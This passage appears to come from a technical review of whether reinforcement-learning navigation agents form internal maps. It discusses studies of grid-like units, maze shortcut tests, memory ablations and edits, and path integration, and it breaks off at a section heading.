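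Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents benefit from their own memories on later trips. In *GOAT-Bench*, sighted agents had to find 5 to 10 objects one after another in an unfamiliar building. Access to memory improved the SPL of networks trained by reinforcement learning about 1.9-fold on later objects. This suggests that an agent can use what it remembers from earlier trips if its training includes several trips in the same building. These networks found more of the objects than systems that built explicit maps, but they took less efficient paths. Khanna and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to the networks' inability to build or use implicit maps.

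## Shortcut tests in mazes

In the memory transplant, the agent that took the shorter path had practised reading another network's memory. Maze tests are more direct. An agent learns one route to a goal, the experimenter opens a shorter one, and the agent either takes it or keeps to the old route. As with animals, taking the shortcut doesn't prove that the agent has a map, because it may have practised on similar openings, seen the new opening, or headed straight for the goal.

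Ruling out all of these at once is difficult, because an agent's map cannot include a door that opens out of its sight. One solution would be to let the agent pass both ends of a hallway at different times without walking through it, then start it in a room where it can see neither end and must move away from the goal to reach the hallway. An agent that knew only the goal's direction would set off the wrong way, whereas an agent with a map could work out that the hallway joins the two places. The tests researchers have run are less strict than this.

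### A position code learned without reward

*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) used shortcuts to test a theory about grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Unlike a place cell, which fires in one spot or a few, a grid cell fires at many spots that form a regular hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules, each with its own lattice spacing.

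According to the theory, an animal can find the direct route between two places by comparing their grid codes. In a corridor where one module repeats every 3 m and another every 4 m, an agent 7 m along has the code (1, 3), the remainders after dividing 7 by 3 and by 4. A goal at 10 m has the code (1, 2). The difference is 0 in the first module and −1, which is equivalent to 3, in the second. The only displacement between −6 m and 6 m that fits both is 3 m forward.

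Banino and colleagues first trained a network to do path integration, with no goals and no reward. A simulated rat wandered around a square arena 2.2 m wide, and an LSTM with 128 units received its speed and turning rate at every step. The LSTM fed a linear layer of 512 units, which fed two sets of output units, one for position and one for heading. The simulator supplied the correct values for both sets. For position, the target for output unit $i$ was

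$$c_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

where $x$ is the rat's true position, $\mu_i$ is the unit's preferred spot and $\sigma$ sets the width of that spot. The target units thus imitate place cells, and each is most active when the rat is near its spot.

After a 15-second walk, the trained network's estimate of its position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) were classed as grid-like because their activity maps had more hexagonal symmetry than nearly all shuffled versions of the same maps. Other units resembled neurons that respond to heading (10.2%) or to the arena's edges (8.7%). Over 100 repetitions of the training, an average of 23% of the units were grid-like. No grid-like units appeared without dropout, which silences a random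 half of the linear layer at each step.

The researchers then built this network into an agent with a camera. The path-integration network received noisy velocity readings and, about 5% of the time, a position estimate from a vision network. A separate LSTM, the policy network, chose the actions. Its inputs included the linear layer's current activity and a copy of that layer's activity from the agent's last visit to the goal. Reward trained only the policy network. The other two continued to learn from correct positions and headings supplied by the simulator, and no gradients passed between them and the policy network.

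The map-like code in this agent therefore came from supervision, and reward only trained the policy network to use it. Wijmans and colleagues instead supplied position as an input and trained everything else by reward. But the two policies start with similar information, since each has a representation of the agent's location and the goal's location.

### Two mazes with new openings

Banino and colleagues compared this "grid cell agent" with two others. The place cell agent received the true activity of the simulated place and head-direction cells for both its current location and the goal. The A3C agent, named after its learning algorithm, had no position code and learned from reward alone.

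The agents trained in mazes with a new layout in every episode. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and moved the agent to a random place in the same maze, from which it could return to the goal for more. In the harder version, doors also opened and closed at random after each visit. Banino and colleagues report these average scores per episode:

| Environment | Grid cell agent | Place cell agent | A3C agent | Professional human player |
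|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rooms, no changing doors | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Several rooms, changing doors | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger maze, changing doors | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | Not tested |
| Sunburst maze | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 | Not tested |

Episodes in the larger maze lasted 210 seconds instead of 90, so its scores are not comparable with the others. The human player had only ten practice episodes in each environment.

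The sunburst maze is a straightened version of one that Tolman used with rats. Five parallel corridors separate the agent's starting point from the goal, and each has a door at the end nearest the start. Only the door at one side was open until the agent first reached the goal. All five then stayed open for the rest of the episode, and the agent restarted from the same point, facing the same way. The agents had trained with changing doors but never in this maze. The grid cell agent mostly switched to the doors on the direct route. Its score corresponds to about 12 visits to the goal per episode, compared with 6 for each of the other agents.

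The second test, the double E-maze, has a central room with three corridors on each side. The goal is at the bottom left or bottom right. The agents trained in this maze for a billion steps. The bottom corridors offer the shortest routes, but during training they stayed closed at both ends, so the agents could not enter them or see inside. On each side, either the top or the middle corridor was open. During the test, all the corridors opened once the agent had reached the goal.

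The grid cell agent took the new corridors, while the others kept to the longer routes they had learned. The place cell agent had done about as well as the grid cell agent during training, so worse navigation overall does not fully explain the large gap between them at test. The effect size (the difference in scores relative to their spread) was 1.89.

The double E-maze rules out practice on the shortcut, since no agent had been inside the bottom corridors. The openings were visible, but seeing them was not enough, because the place cell agent also had a camera and failed to use the openings. Neither maze rules out the possibility that an agent simply headed toward the goal. In both, the best new route is the one closest to the goal's direction, so an agent that knew this direction and could steer around visible walls would find it.

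Banino and colleagues claim roughly the same. They designed the sunburst maze to test whether the agent could follow an accurate heading, and they describe its ability as vector-based navigation combined with a way of avoiding barriers. In the larger maze, the agent's estimate of its future reward closely followed the straight-line distance to the goal. An agent that had learned the maze's layout should have based its estimate on the walkable distance. The shortcuts are good evidence that the agent tracks its position relative to the goal, but not that it remembers the walls.

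### Giving the agent a false goal

The researchers also tested whether the agent uses the stored goal code. In an open arena, they waited until the agent had reached the goal six times, then replaced the stored code with the code for a random place it had visited. The agent went directly to that place and circled there, although the goal was not there. Changing the code changed where the agent went, which is stronger evidence that the agent uses the code than a decoder can provide. Agents trained without a goal code scored 123 in this arena, close to the A3C agent's 112 and far below the complete agent's 289.

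To test whether the grid-like units matter more than others, Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code. Silencing the most grid-like quarter reduced the average score to 126.1, compared with 152.5 for a random quarter and 151.7 for units with patchy activity that was not grid-like. The grid-like units therefore contributed more, but the difference was only about 17%. The researchers suggest it was small because they had trained this agent with a changing 20% of the goal code missing, so that it would not fail outright when they silenced units.

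The comparison with random units may also be slightly unfair. The researchers excluded units strongly tuned to heading from the random selection, but grid-like units can be tuned to heading too, as 11% of them were in the original path-integration network. Silencing the most grid-like units may therefore have removed some heading information that silencing the random units did not.

### The dispute over grid-like units

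Banino and colleagues concluded that grid-like units emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate." If so, any agent that learns to track its own position might develop them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, varying the architecture, training settings and targets. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one to be counted as having them.

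The result depended mainly on the form of the target. Networks trained to output plain coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did most of those trained on simple bumps like the ones Banino and colleagues used. Grids appeared when each target unit had a ring of inhibition around its preferred spot, roughly of the form

$$f(d) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

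where $d$ is the distance from the spot, the first term is the central bump and the second is a wider bump of inhibition. Subtracting the wider bump cancels patterns that vary slowly across the arena, and the smoothness of both bumps suppresses patterns that vary quickly. What remains is a preference for patterns that repeat at one intermediate spacing. With no inhibition ($\alpha_I = 0$) there is no such preference.

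Only a narrow range of these targets produced grids, and the target width the programmer chose set the spacing of the grid. Real place cells have no such ring of inhibition. Their firing fields also vary in width, and many cells fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets this variety, the networks tracked position as well as before but developed no grids.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defended a link between path integration and grids. Their networks developed regular hexagonal grids when the targets had inhibitory rings and the units' activity could not be negative, and they derived a theory explaining why. But one of their networks developed the same grids without path integration. They also found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network were no more grid-like than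 smoothed random noise.

Researchers also continued to disagree about simple bumps without inhibition. Sorscher's group released code in which these bumps produce square lattices, using a network similar to that of Banino and colleagues. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, found that the lattices disappeared with less dropout, a lower learning rate or a different optimizer, although the network still tracked its position well. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), the same group concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from artificial ones. Lattices may not require path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports lattices in a vision network without memory, where they were hexagonal only with a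 low learning rate and strict limits on the size of each update.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the dispute and gives path integration a smaller role. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal patterns, but the lattices of different units are rotated relative to one another. Adding path integration aligns them, as in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells require path integration, an accurate position code, and biological constraints such as low, non-negative activity. They also describe trained networks that can track position without their grid units, because other units, whose activity forms parallel bands, do the path integration.

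This dispute doesn't change the agents' maze scores or the false-goal result. The linear layer encodes position in a form the policy network can use, whatever pattern its units make. But the dispute does weaken the claim that the grid pattern makes shortcuts possible, especially since the silencing experiment ranked units by a score that smoothed noise can match. The place cell agent shows that an accurate position code is not enough, but its code may just have been harder for the policy network to use. A useful control would be an agent that, like the blind agent, receives plain coordinates for itself and the goal, but Banino and colleagues don't describe one.

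### Reusing what the agent has just explored

The A3C agent, which learned only from reward, did not take the shortcuts. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, studied a similar agent in the same simulator. They simplified a design by Mirowski and colleagues (2017), in which an agent learns from reward and auxiliary losses. The agent's only inputs are the camera image, its last action and its last reward.

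The agent has 1,200 steps to reach a goal in a maze as often as it can. After each visit it goes back to a starting point while the goal stays in place, so an agent that remembers what it found can return faster. Dhiman and colleagues measured this with the latency ratio, which Mirowski and colleagues had introduced:

$$\text{latency ratio} = \frac{\tau_1}{(\tau_N - \tau_1)/(N-1)}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the step at which the agent first reaches the goal, $\tau_N$ is the step of its last visit, and $N$ is the number of visits. Suppose it reaches the goal at steps 300, 400, 520 and 600. The first search took 300 steps and the three later trips took 100 on average, so the ratio is 3. If the agent learned nothing useful from its first search, the ratio should be about 1.

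A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the agent has a map, because remembering only the goal's direction would also shorten later trips. The measure is meaningful only when the agent has to discover where the goal is, so it doesn't apply to PointGoal navigation.

Dhiman and colleagues generated 1,100 random mazes and varied what stayed the same between training and testing. They also compared the agent's later paths with the approximate shortest paths.

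| Training | Test | Latency ratio | Later paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maze, fixed goal | Same maze | About 1, since the agent already knows the goal | Close to the shortest |
| One maze, new goal each episode | Same maze | Above 1 on average | Longer than the shortest |
| 1,000 mazes, new goal each episode | Ten of those mazes | Close to 1 | Much longer than the shortest |
| Up to 1,000 mazes, new goal each episode | 100 unseen mazes | No measurable reuse | No sign of shortest-path planning |

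Agents trained in a single maze reused what they knew of it. They could do this by storing its layout in their weights and remembering only the goal. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes showed no reuse, even in mazes from its training set. Apparently it had not stored their layouts or acquired the ability to learn a maze's layout during an episode. Rewards in unseen mazes rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then levelled off. Dhiman and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned a general way of exploring that works in most mazes.

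They also tested the agent in two very simple mazes with two routes to the goal. In a square loop, the agent took the shorter route in 50.4% of cases, no better than chance, and tended to go whichever way it was facing at the start. In the other maze, where the initial heading did not favour either route, it took the shorter route in 42.6% of cases, with a wide margin of error.

These results seem to contradict the later ones with blind agents, but the agents received different information and rewards. The blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues always received its own position and the goal's coordinates. Dhiman and colleagues' agent had to find the goal first and, after every restart, work out from images where it was. The blind agent's shaped reward indicated the shorter way around each obstacle, while the maze agent earned rewards for reaching the goal and for collecting apples scattered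 around the maze.

The amount of training probably matters too, since the blind agent practised for 2 billion steps. The number of environments is a less likely explanation, because 1,000 mazes is about twice the blind agent's 483 buildings. But buildings share regularities that random mazes lack, so general knowledge is more useful in them.

The tests also measured different things, because the first blind agent never made a second trip from which to calculate a latency ratio.

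Of these differences, access to position has the most support from other experiments. Banino and colleagues also had agents search for a goal and return to it in mazes that changed every episode. In mazes where no doors changed, the agent with a learned position code scored 2.5 times as much as the A3C agent, and the agent given the true place code scored almost twice as much as the A3C agent. The later results from *GOAT-Bench* also show that agents trained by reinforcement learning can reuse experience in unfamiliar places.

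### How often the shortcut is open

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the effect of practice instead of trying to exclude it. Their agent moves around a small simulated maze and sees the distance and colour of the walls along 12 lines of sight. The goal is always at the far end of a corridor in the top right corner. A pink wall in the middle of the corridor can block a shortcut to the goal. In each training episode, the wall is absent with a fixed probability $p$. When it is present, the agent has to take a longer route.

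The agent has a recurrent layer of 64 units and learns by PPO. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Liu and Borisyuk froze copies of the network at 36 points in training and tested each in 50 episodes with the shortcut open and 50 with it closed.

All the agents soon learned the longer route, but they learned the shortcut at very different speeds. When it was open in 10% of training episodes, agents used it about half the time by the end of training. When it was open in at least 30%, they used it almost every time. Practice may also have helped Banino and colleagues' agents in the sunburst maze, because they had trained where doors often opened and closed and could have learned to try new openings. But the comparison agents had the same training, so it can't explain why only the grid cell agent took the shortcuts.

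Liu and Borisyuk's experiment shows how a network's internal activity changes as it learns a shortcut. It doesn't test whether an agent can acquire a map during an episode, because the goal and all the walls except the pink one never moved, so the agents could store the layout in their weights.

Liu and Borisyuk mapped each unit's average activity across the maze and measured how much it varied within small patches. The maps became smoother early in training, as the agents learned the longer route, and then changed little while shortcut use continued to improve. A stable representation of position was therefore not enough for the agents to use the shortcut consistently.

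The network's response to the pink wall developed differently. Liu and Borisyuk measured this response by comparing each unit's activity map in closed and open episodes. The response weakened early in training, though least in the agents that saw the wall most often. Later it became strongest in the agents that used the shortcut most. They conclude that using a landmark strengthens its representation more than seeing it does. But an agent that uses the shortcut also approaches the same places from different directions in open and closed episodes, which could change the maps even if no unit responded to the wall.

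They also looked for a representation of the planned route. They measured how far apart the network's activity before entering the corridor was between runs where the agent later took the shortcut and runs where it took the longer way. This distance grew during training along with shortcut use. To check that this didn't just reflect changes in behaviour, they led all the agents through the same recorded actions, and the distance still grew.

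The networks learned to distinguish the two routes, but this is weak evidence of planning. In the check with recorded actions, the agents weren't choosing their own moves, so the separation must have come from differences in what they saw on the way. Liu and Borisyuk suggest silencing the units with the strongest representations to see whether the agents' behaviour changes, but leave that experiment for future work.

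## Whether the agent acts on what can be decoded

To learn whether an agent uses a fact that a decoder finds in its memory, a researcher has to change the part of the memory that carries the fact and observe what the agent does next. If the agent relies on the fact, its behaviour should change to match the altered fact.

Suppose an agent is heading for the kitchen, and a decoder reads from its memory that the left-hand door is closed. An experimenter then changes the memory so that the decoder reports an open door. If the agent relies on this record, it should now try to go through the left-hand door, which is still closed. If it wanders about or stops in the wrong place, the experimenter has probably just damaged the memory. Almost any large change to a network's memory will make it navigate worse, so a lower score is much weaker evidence that the agent uses the record than a predicted mistake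 is. When Banino and colleagues gave their agent a false goal, it made a predicted mistake, but silencing its grid-like units only lowered its score.

The usual control is an equally large change in a random direction. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used a stricter one in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Their network was trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. It sees the whole maze and has no memory, but 11 of the 128 channels in one layer respond to the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity recorded in other mazes. The network's preferred move at a fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% measures how much the swap disturbs the network for reasons unrelated to the cheese's location.

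### A maze agent that keeps its memory

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) combined correlations with interventions in an agent that has to discover its surroundings. The agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell has a 30% chance of being blocked. It sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it and receives neither its own position nor the goal's. Its network is a GRU, a relative of the LSTM that carries a single vector of 128 numbers from step to step. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, so it can use what it found on one trip to shorten the next.

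Li and Liu trained the network by an evolutionary method instead of PPO. In each generation, they made 100,000 copies of the network, changed the weights of each copy slightly at random, and ran every copy in the same 200 new mazes. They ranked the copies by the length of their last successful trip and moved the original weights towards the changes that had ranked well. The standard form of this update is

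$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\, \epsilon_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the random change to copy $i$, $F_i$ is its score based on rank, $n$ is the number of copies, $\sigma$ is the size of the changes and $\eta$ sets how far the weights move. Unlike the blind agent's shaped reward, this score depends only on how long the last trip was.

The agent's paths became substantially shorter after about 8,000 generations. In 10,000 mazes it had not seen, the trained agent reached the goal 96% of the time, and its last trips were close to the shortest possible, with a path optimality of 0.92.

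### Comparing memories with pictures of paths

To compare the agent's memory with its behaviour, Li and Liu turned each path into a greyscale image of 21 × 21 pixels. The brightness of the pixel at $(u, v)$ is

$$I(u,v) = \max_i \, \max\left(0,\ \alpha - \beta\, d_i(u,v)\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the pixel to the $i$-th point on the path, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the brightness fades. The path appears as a bright ridge that gets darker on both sides. Two paths that run close together produce similar images, even if one has more steps.

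The researchers kept replaying the observations from a good path until the network's memory settled into a repeating loop, and used only the loops that produced the right moves. They did not use memories from ordinary trips.

They then applied canonical correlation analysis to the 128 numbers in the memory and the 441 pixels in the image. This method finds a pair of weighted sums, one of the memory numbers and one of the pixels, that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Each pair is called a mode. The first ten modes all had correlations above 0.8, so the memory contains much more information about the path than its length and general direction.

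However, the images contain no walls. A blocked cell affects an image only if the path bends around it. The correlations therefore show that the memory holds a detailed record of the path, but not whether it also holds a map.

The baseline for these correlations is also weak. Li and Liu write that random networks reached only about 0.1 to 0.2, but one of their graphs shows strong correlations in the first few modes, followed by a rapid drop. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the control in more detail in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, a follow-up with the same first author. For each step of a path, they generated random numbers and adjusted them to produce the same move as the trained agent. Such a state reflects the current move but nothing earlier. The control therefore shows that the current move can't account for all ten modes, but not that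 a network needs training to record a path, because the random states were never updated by the observations along the path.

### Making the agent forget a maze

In their introduction, Li and Liu report that perturbing the most correlated dimensions of the memory doubled the agent's path length and halved its success rate. Their detailed results instead measure the number of steps before the agent settles on a route. They started the agent with a memory taken from an agent that had already solved the maze, and randomized different parts of it. They typically chose the top 5 to 10 dimensions from the correlation analysis.

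| Memory at the start | Most common time to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| Normal start, with no knowledge of the maze | About 250 steps |
| Complete memory from the solved maze | About 50 steps |
| Most correlated dimensions kept, the rest randomized | About 50 steps |
| Most correlated dimensions randomized, the rest kept | About 250 steps |

The last two rows act as controls for each other. Randomizing most of the memory did no visible harm, so general damage would not explain why randomizing a few dimensions removed the whole advantage. In the last row, the agent still learned the maze about as fast as one that had never been there, so it had apparently lost its knowledge of this maze but kept its ability to navigate.

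The doubled path length and halved success rate are harder to interpret. Li and Liu say they sometimes disturbed weakly correlated dimensions for comparison, but they don't give the path lengths or success rates from those tests. They also repeated the disturbance during some runs, which could stop the agent from learning anything new about the maze and so lower its success rate even if it had no map.

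The experiment supports the claim that the agent acts on information about its route. Li and Liu go further and conclude that the network has internalized direction and distance and uses them to avoid obstacles. But the transplanted memory came from an agent that had already settled on a good path in the same maze, and repeating that path would be enough to explain the 50 steps. Li and Liu also selected the important dimensions by how well they matched paths, which favours information about routes over information about walls.

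Two further tests would help to distinguish a map from a remembered route. The experimenter could block the route after transplanting the memory and see whether the agent immediately takes the best detour through cells it has seen but not used. The experimenter could also transplant a memory from a different maze and see whether the agent tries to follow that maze's route, which would be a specific and predictable change in behaviour.

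### Switching off individual units

In an earlier study, *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) looked for single units that navigation agents depend on. The agents have a camera and a GRU of 512 units. The PointGoal agents receive the distance and direction to the goal at every step. The ObjectGoal agents must find a named type of object, such as a bowl, without being given its location.

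The method, called iSEE, starts by leading trained and untrained agents along paths that a person has walked, with deliberate collisions and repeat visits. The researchers then train gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, to predict facts from all 512 units. The facts include whether a nearby position is reachable, whether the target is visible and how far the agent is from its start. Finally, each unit receives a SHAP value, which measures its contribution to the trees' prediction:

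$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R) \right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of units, $R$ is an order in which to add them, $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in that order, and $f$ is the prediction from a given set of units. If either of two units alone raises the predicted probability by 0.4, and adding the other has no further effect, each gets a value of 0.2.

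In the better ObjectGoal agent, one unit was more active when the target was visible and another when the way ahead was blocked. The trees' predictions for the position directly ahead had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth, higher than for untrained networks. The trees could hardly predict collisions, unlike the blind agent's collision probe.

SHAP values explain the trees' predictions rather than the agent's behavior. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore tested what the agents needed by disabling the highest-ranked units, which they did by holding each at its average activity.

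| Agent | Units switched off | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectGoal | 10 for target visibility | Large drop in SPL |
| ObjectGoal | Units for reachable positions | Smaller drop in SPL, higher success rate |
| ObjectGoal | Up to 50 random units | Little effect |
| PointGoal | Up to 50 for reachable positions | Almost no effect |
| PointGoal | 50 for distance from the start | SPL and success rate close to zero |
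| PointGoal | Up to 50 random units | Almost no effect |

The ObjectGoal agent evidently uses some of the units that carry information about reachable positions, since its paths became less efficient without them. But the researchers don't report a specific mistake, such as trying to walk through an obstacle that the agent would normally avoid. They suggest that the success rate rose because the agent explored more.

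For the PointGoal agents, the trees could predict reachable positions even from untrained networks. When the researchers switched off the 50 highest-ranked units in one agent, it still navigated normally. The agent may not need information about reachable positions, or the other 462 units may also contain that information.

The result for distance from the start does not establish that the agent needs a record of its progress. The top-ranked unit was almost constant throughout each episode. Six of the 50 units were also among the top 50 for distance to the goal, and switching off only those six drastically reduced performance because the agent lost access to one of its inputs. Switching off 50 random units would not reveal this problem, since a random choice of 50 from 512 includes fewer than one of the six on average.

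The agents also used information not on the researchers' list. Switching off half of the units that seemed irrelevant to every learned concept reduced the PointGoal agent's SPL from 71.4% to 31.4%. Like the memory ablations on a real robot in a later section, this result shows that an agent needs something in its memory but doesn't show what it is.

### Editing a single wall

A more convincing experiment would change only the record of one wall in an agent's memory. If the experimenter edits the memory to show a wall across an open doorway, the agent should choose another way before it gets there. If the experimenter erases a real wall from the memory, the agent should walk into it. No one seems to have published this test for a reward-trained agent that has to remember where walls are, but researchers have run similar tests on other networks.

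In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited an agent's plan. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It sees the whole board, and its recurrent memory has the same grid layout, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Linear probes can predict from these numbers whether the agent will later step on a square, and from which direction.

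The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the memory by adding vectors that the probes had learned:

$$m'_{x,y} = m_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $m_{x,y}$ is the memory for one square and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for answer $k$. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the long route, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random vectors of similar size. The results with random vectors varied widely, but the difference is still large.

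This is a specific change, because the agent still solved the puzzle and took the route the researchers had chosen. However, they edited where the agent intended to go, not what it remembered about the board, whose walls were always in view.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, came closer to editing a wall. Their networks read a maze as a text list of open connections between cells and write out the path. They found features for individual connections using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activity as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. Switching on a connection feature is equivalent to removing a wall, and switching it off to adding one.

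Editing the networks' internal record of a maze to open or close a connection could change the path to suit the altered maze, but opening connections worked better. In one of the two networks, opening a connection worked in 35% of cases, while closing one never worked because the test mazes for closing contained one more connection than this network could handle. The experiment shows that a network can act on an internal record of a maze's layout. However, these networks learned to predict correct paths rather than to earn reward, and they received the complete layout as input.

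The second agent from the memory transplant would be a good subject for the missing experiment, because it starts with hardly any other information about the building. The experimenter could lead the first agent along pairs of paths that differ only in whether a brief attempt to enter a doorway succeeds. The difference between the two final memories, averaged across pairs, would give a vector for a wall in that doorway. Adding this vector to the memory of a trip on which the doorway was open should make the second agent avoid the doorway from the start. A vector for a wall far from any sensible route should leave the agent's path unchanged, as should a random vector of the same size.

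The experimenter would have to judge the result before the second agent reached the doorway, because the agent could then tell from its position readings that the way was open. A failed edit would be harder to interpret than a successful one, because the memory could still record the wall in a form that adding a vector doesn't change.

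## Tracking position without GPS

The blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues never had to work out where it was, because the simulator supplied its exact position at every step. An agent without such a sensor has to estimate each of its movements and add them up. It senses a movement relative to the direction it is facing, so it must rotate the movement by its current heading before adding it:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + R(\theta_t)\, m_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \omega_t, \qquad R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

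Here $p_t$ is the estimated position, $\theta_t$ the estimated heading, $m_t$ the latest movement (how far ahead and how far to the left) and $\omega_t$ the latest turn. If an agent turns 30° left at its starting point and then moves forward 0.25 m, the rotation converts this movement into 0.22 m ahead and 0.125 m to the left of the start.

Heading errors do the most damage because they distort every later movement. Suppose the agent's heading estimate is off by 5°, half the angle of the blind agent's turns, and its other measurements are perfect. After a straight walk of 10 m, its position estimate is off by 2 × 10 × sin 2.5°, or 0.87 m. The error exceeds the 0.2 m success radius after 2.3 m.

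A heading error that keeps growing is worse. If the agent misjudges its heading by a further 0.1° with every forward move, its position estimate is off by 0.36 m after 10 m and by 1.41 m after 20 m, so doubling the distance almost quadruples the error. Unrelated errors in the length of each step partly cancel out, so 40 steps with typical errors of 1 cm produce a total error of about 6 cm. Path integration cannot remove accumulated errors without outside evidence, such as a familiar landmark. The next section describes a real robot that combines prediction with correction.

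### Position in the memory of maze agents

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) examined whether maze agents that were never given their position held it in memory. Dhiman and colleagues later simplified the design of these agents. The agent sees a small colour image. As in Banino and colleagues' mazes, it earns 10 points each time it reaches the goal and then restarts elsewhere in the maze. It also earns 1 or 2 points for each piece of fruit.

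The simplest agents receive only the image. The more elaborate ones also receive their own velocity, which is what path integration requires, along with their last action and reward. They have two LSTM layers, one above the other, and learn from one or both of two auxiliary losses:

- **Depth.** The agent predicts the distance to whatever is in view, on a coarse grid of 4 × 16 cells.
- **Loop closure.** The agent predicts whether it has returned to a place it visited earlier in the episode. The label is positive only if the agent has been far away in the meantime, so standing still doesn't count.

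The loop-closure labels come from adding up the agent's velocity, so this loss indirectly trains the network on position. The depth loss doesn't, so an agent with only that loss is a cleaner test of whether position tracking emerges by itself.

Mirowski and colleagues divided each maze into 50 to 135 locations and trained a linear decoder to identify the agent's location from its top LSTM layer. For agents without memory, the decoder used the last layer of the image network. The table gives the decoder's accuracy and the average score for the best agent of each type.

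| Maze | Image only, no memory | Image only, one LSTM layer | Velocity, two LSTM layers, depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3%, 84 points | 88.6%, 110 points | 95.4%, 122 points |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6%, 111 points | 80.4%, 155 points | 94.0%, 202 points |
| Small, new goal each episode | 51.8%, 64 points | 51.1%, 66 points | 85.5%, 91 points |
| Large, new goal each episode | 30.0%, 77 points | 33.4%, 51 points | 72.4%, 109 points |
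| I-maze, new goal each episode | 42.2%, 102 points | 87.8%, 203 points | 62.3%, 269 points |

In the first four mazes, the decoder locates the agent with depth prediction most accurately, and that agent also scores highest. The exception is the I-maze, which is shaped like a capital I and has the goal in one of its four arms. There, the decoder locates the plain LSTM agent far more accurately, but the agent with depth prediction scores 66 points more and returns to the goal faster, in 2.5 seconds on average instead of 3.2.

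Mirowski and colleagues attribute this to the maze's symmetry. Its two halves look nearly identical, and the same moves lead to diagonally opposite arms, so an agent can choose well without knowing which half it is in. If its memory represented each spot and its counterpart identically, a decoder would be right only about half the time. They found some support for this in a related agent with the loop-closure loss and a different form of depth prediction. A t-SNE plot of its top layer showed two main clusters for the four goal locations, while the plain LSTM agent's plot showed four. They suggest that the lower layer supplies the missing information about the goal. That layer might also hold the agent's position, which the decoder would have missed because it never read that layer.

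The comparison shows that an agent can earn more reward than another even when its position is harder to decode. It can't show that a less decodable position helps, because the agents also differ in their inputs, layers and losses. In addition, the plain LSTM agent trained with clipped rewards, which made an apple worth as much as the goal.

The large maze with changing goals shows the opposite mismatch. The decoder located the agent trained with depth prediction 72.4% of the time and the agent trained with all the auxiliary losses 81.5% of the time. But neither agent returned to the goal appreciably faster than it had first found it, so a decodable position was evidently not enough for an efficient return. The agent with depth prediction took 15.4 seconds to find the goal the first time and 15.0 seconds on later trips.

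These results are also weak evidence of path integration. The walls stayed in place throughout training, so the weights could store what each location looks like, and a decoder could recover the position of even an agent without memory. When an agent restarts in a random place, its velocity carries no information about where it is. The decoder's uncertainty rises sharply at that point and falls as the agent sees more of the maze, which suggests that the agent recognises its surroundings. Velocity may help the agent keep track of its position afterwards, but the table doesn't separate the effect of velocity from that of depth prediction.

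### Taking the position sensor away

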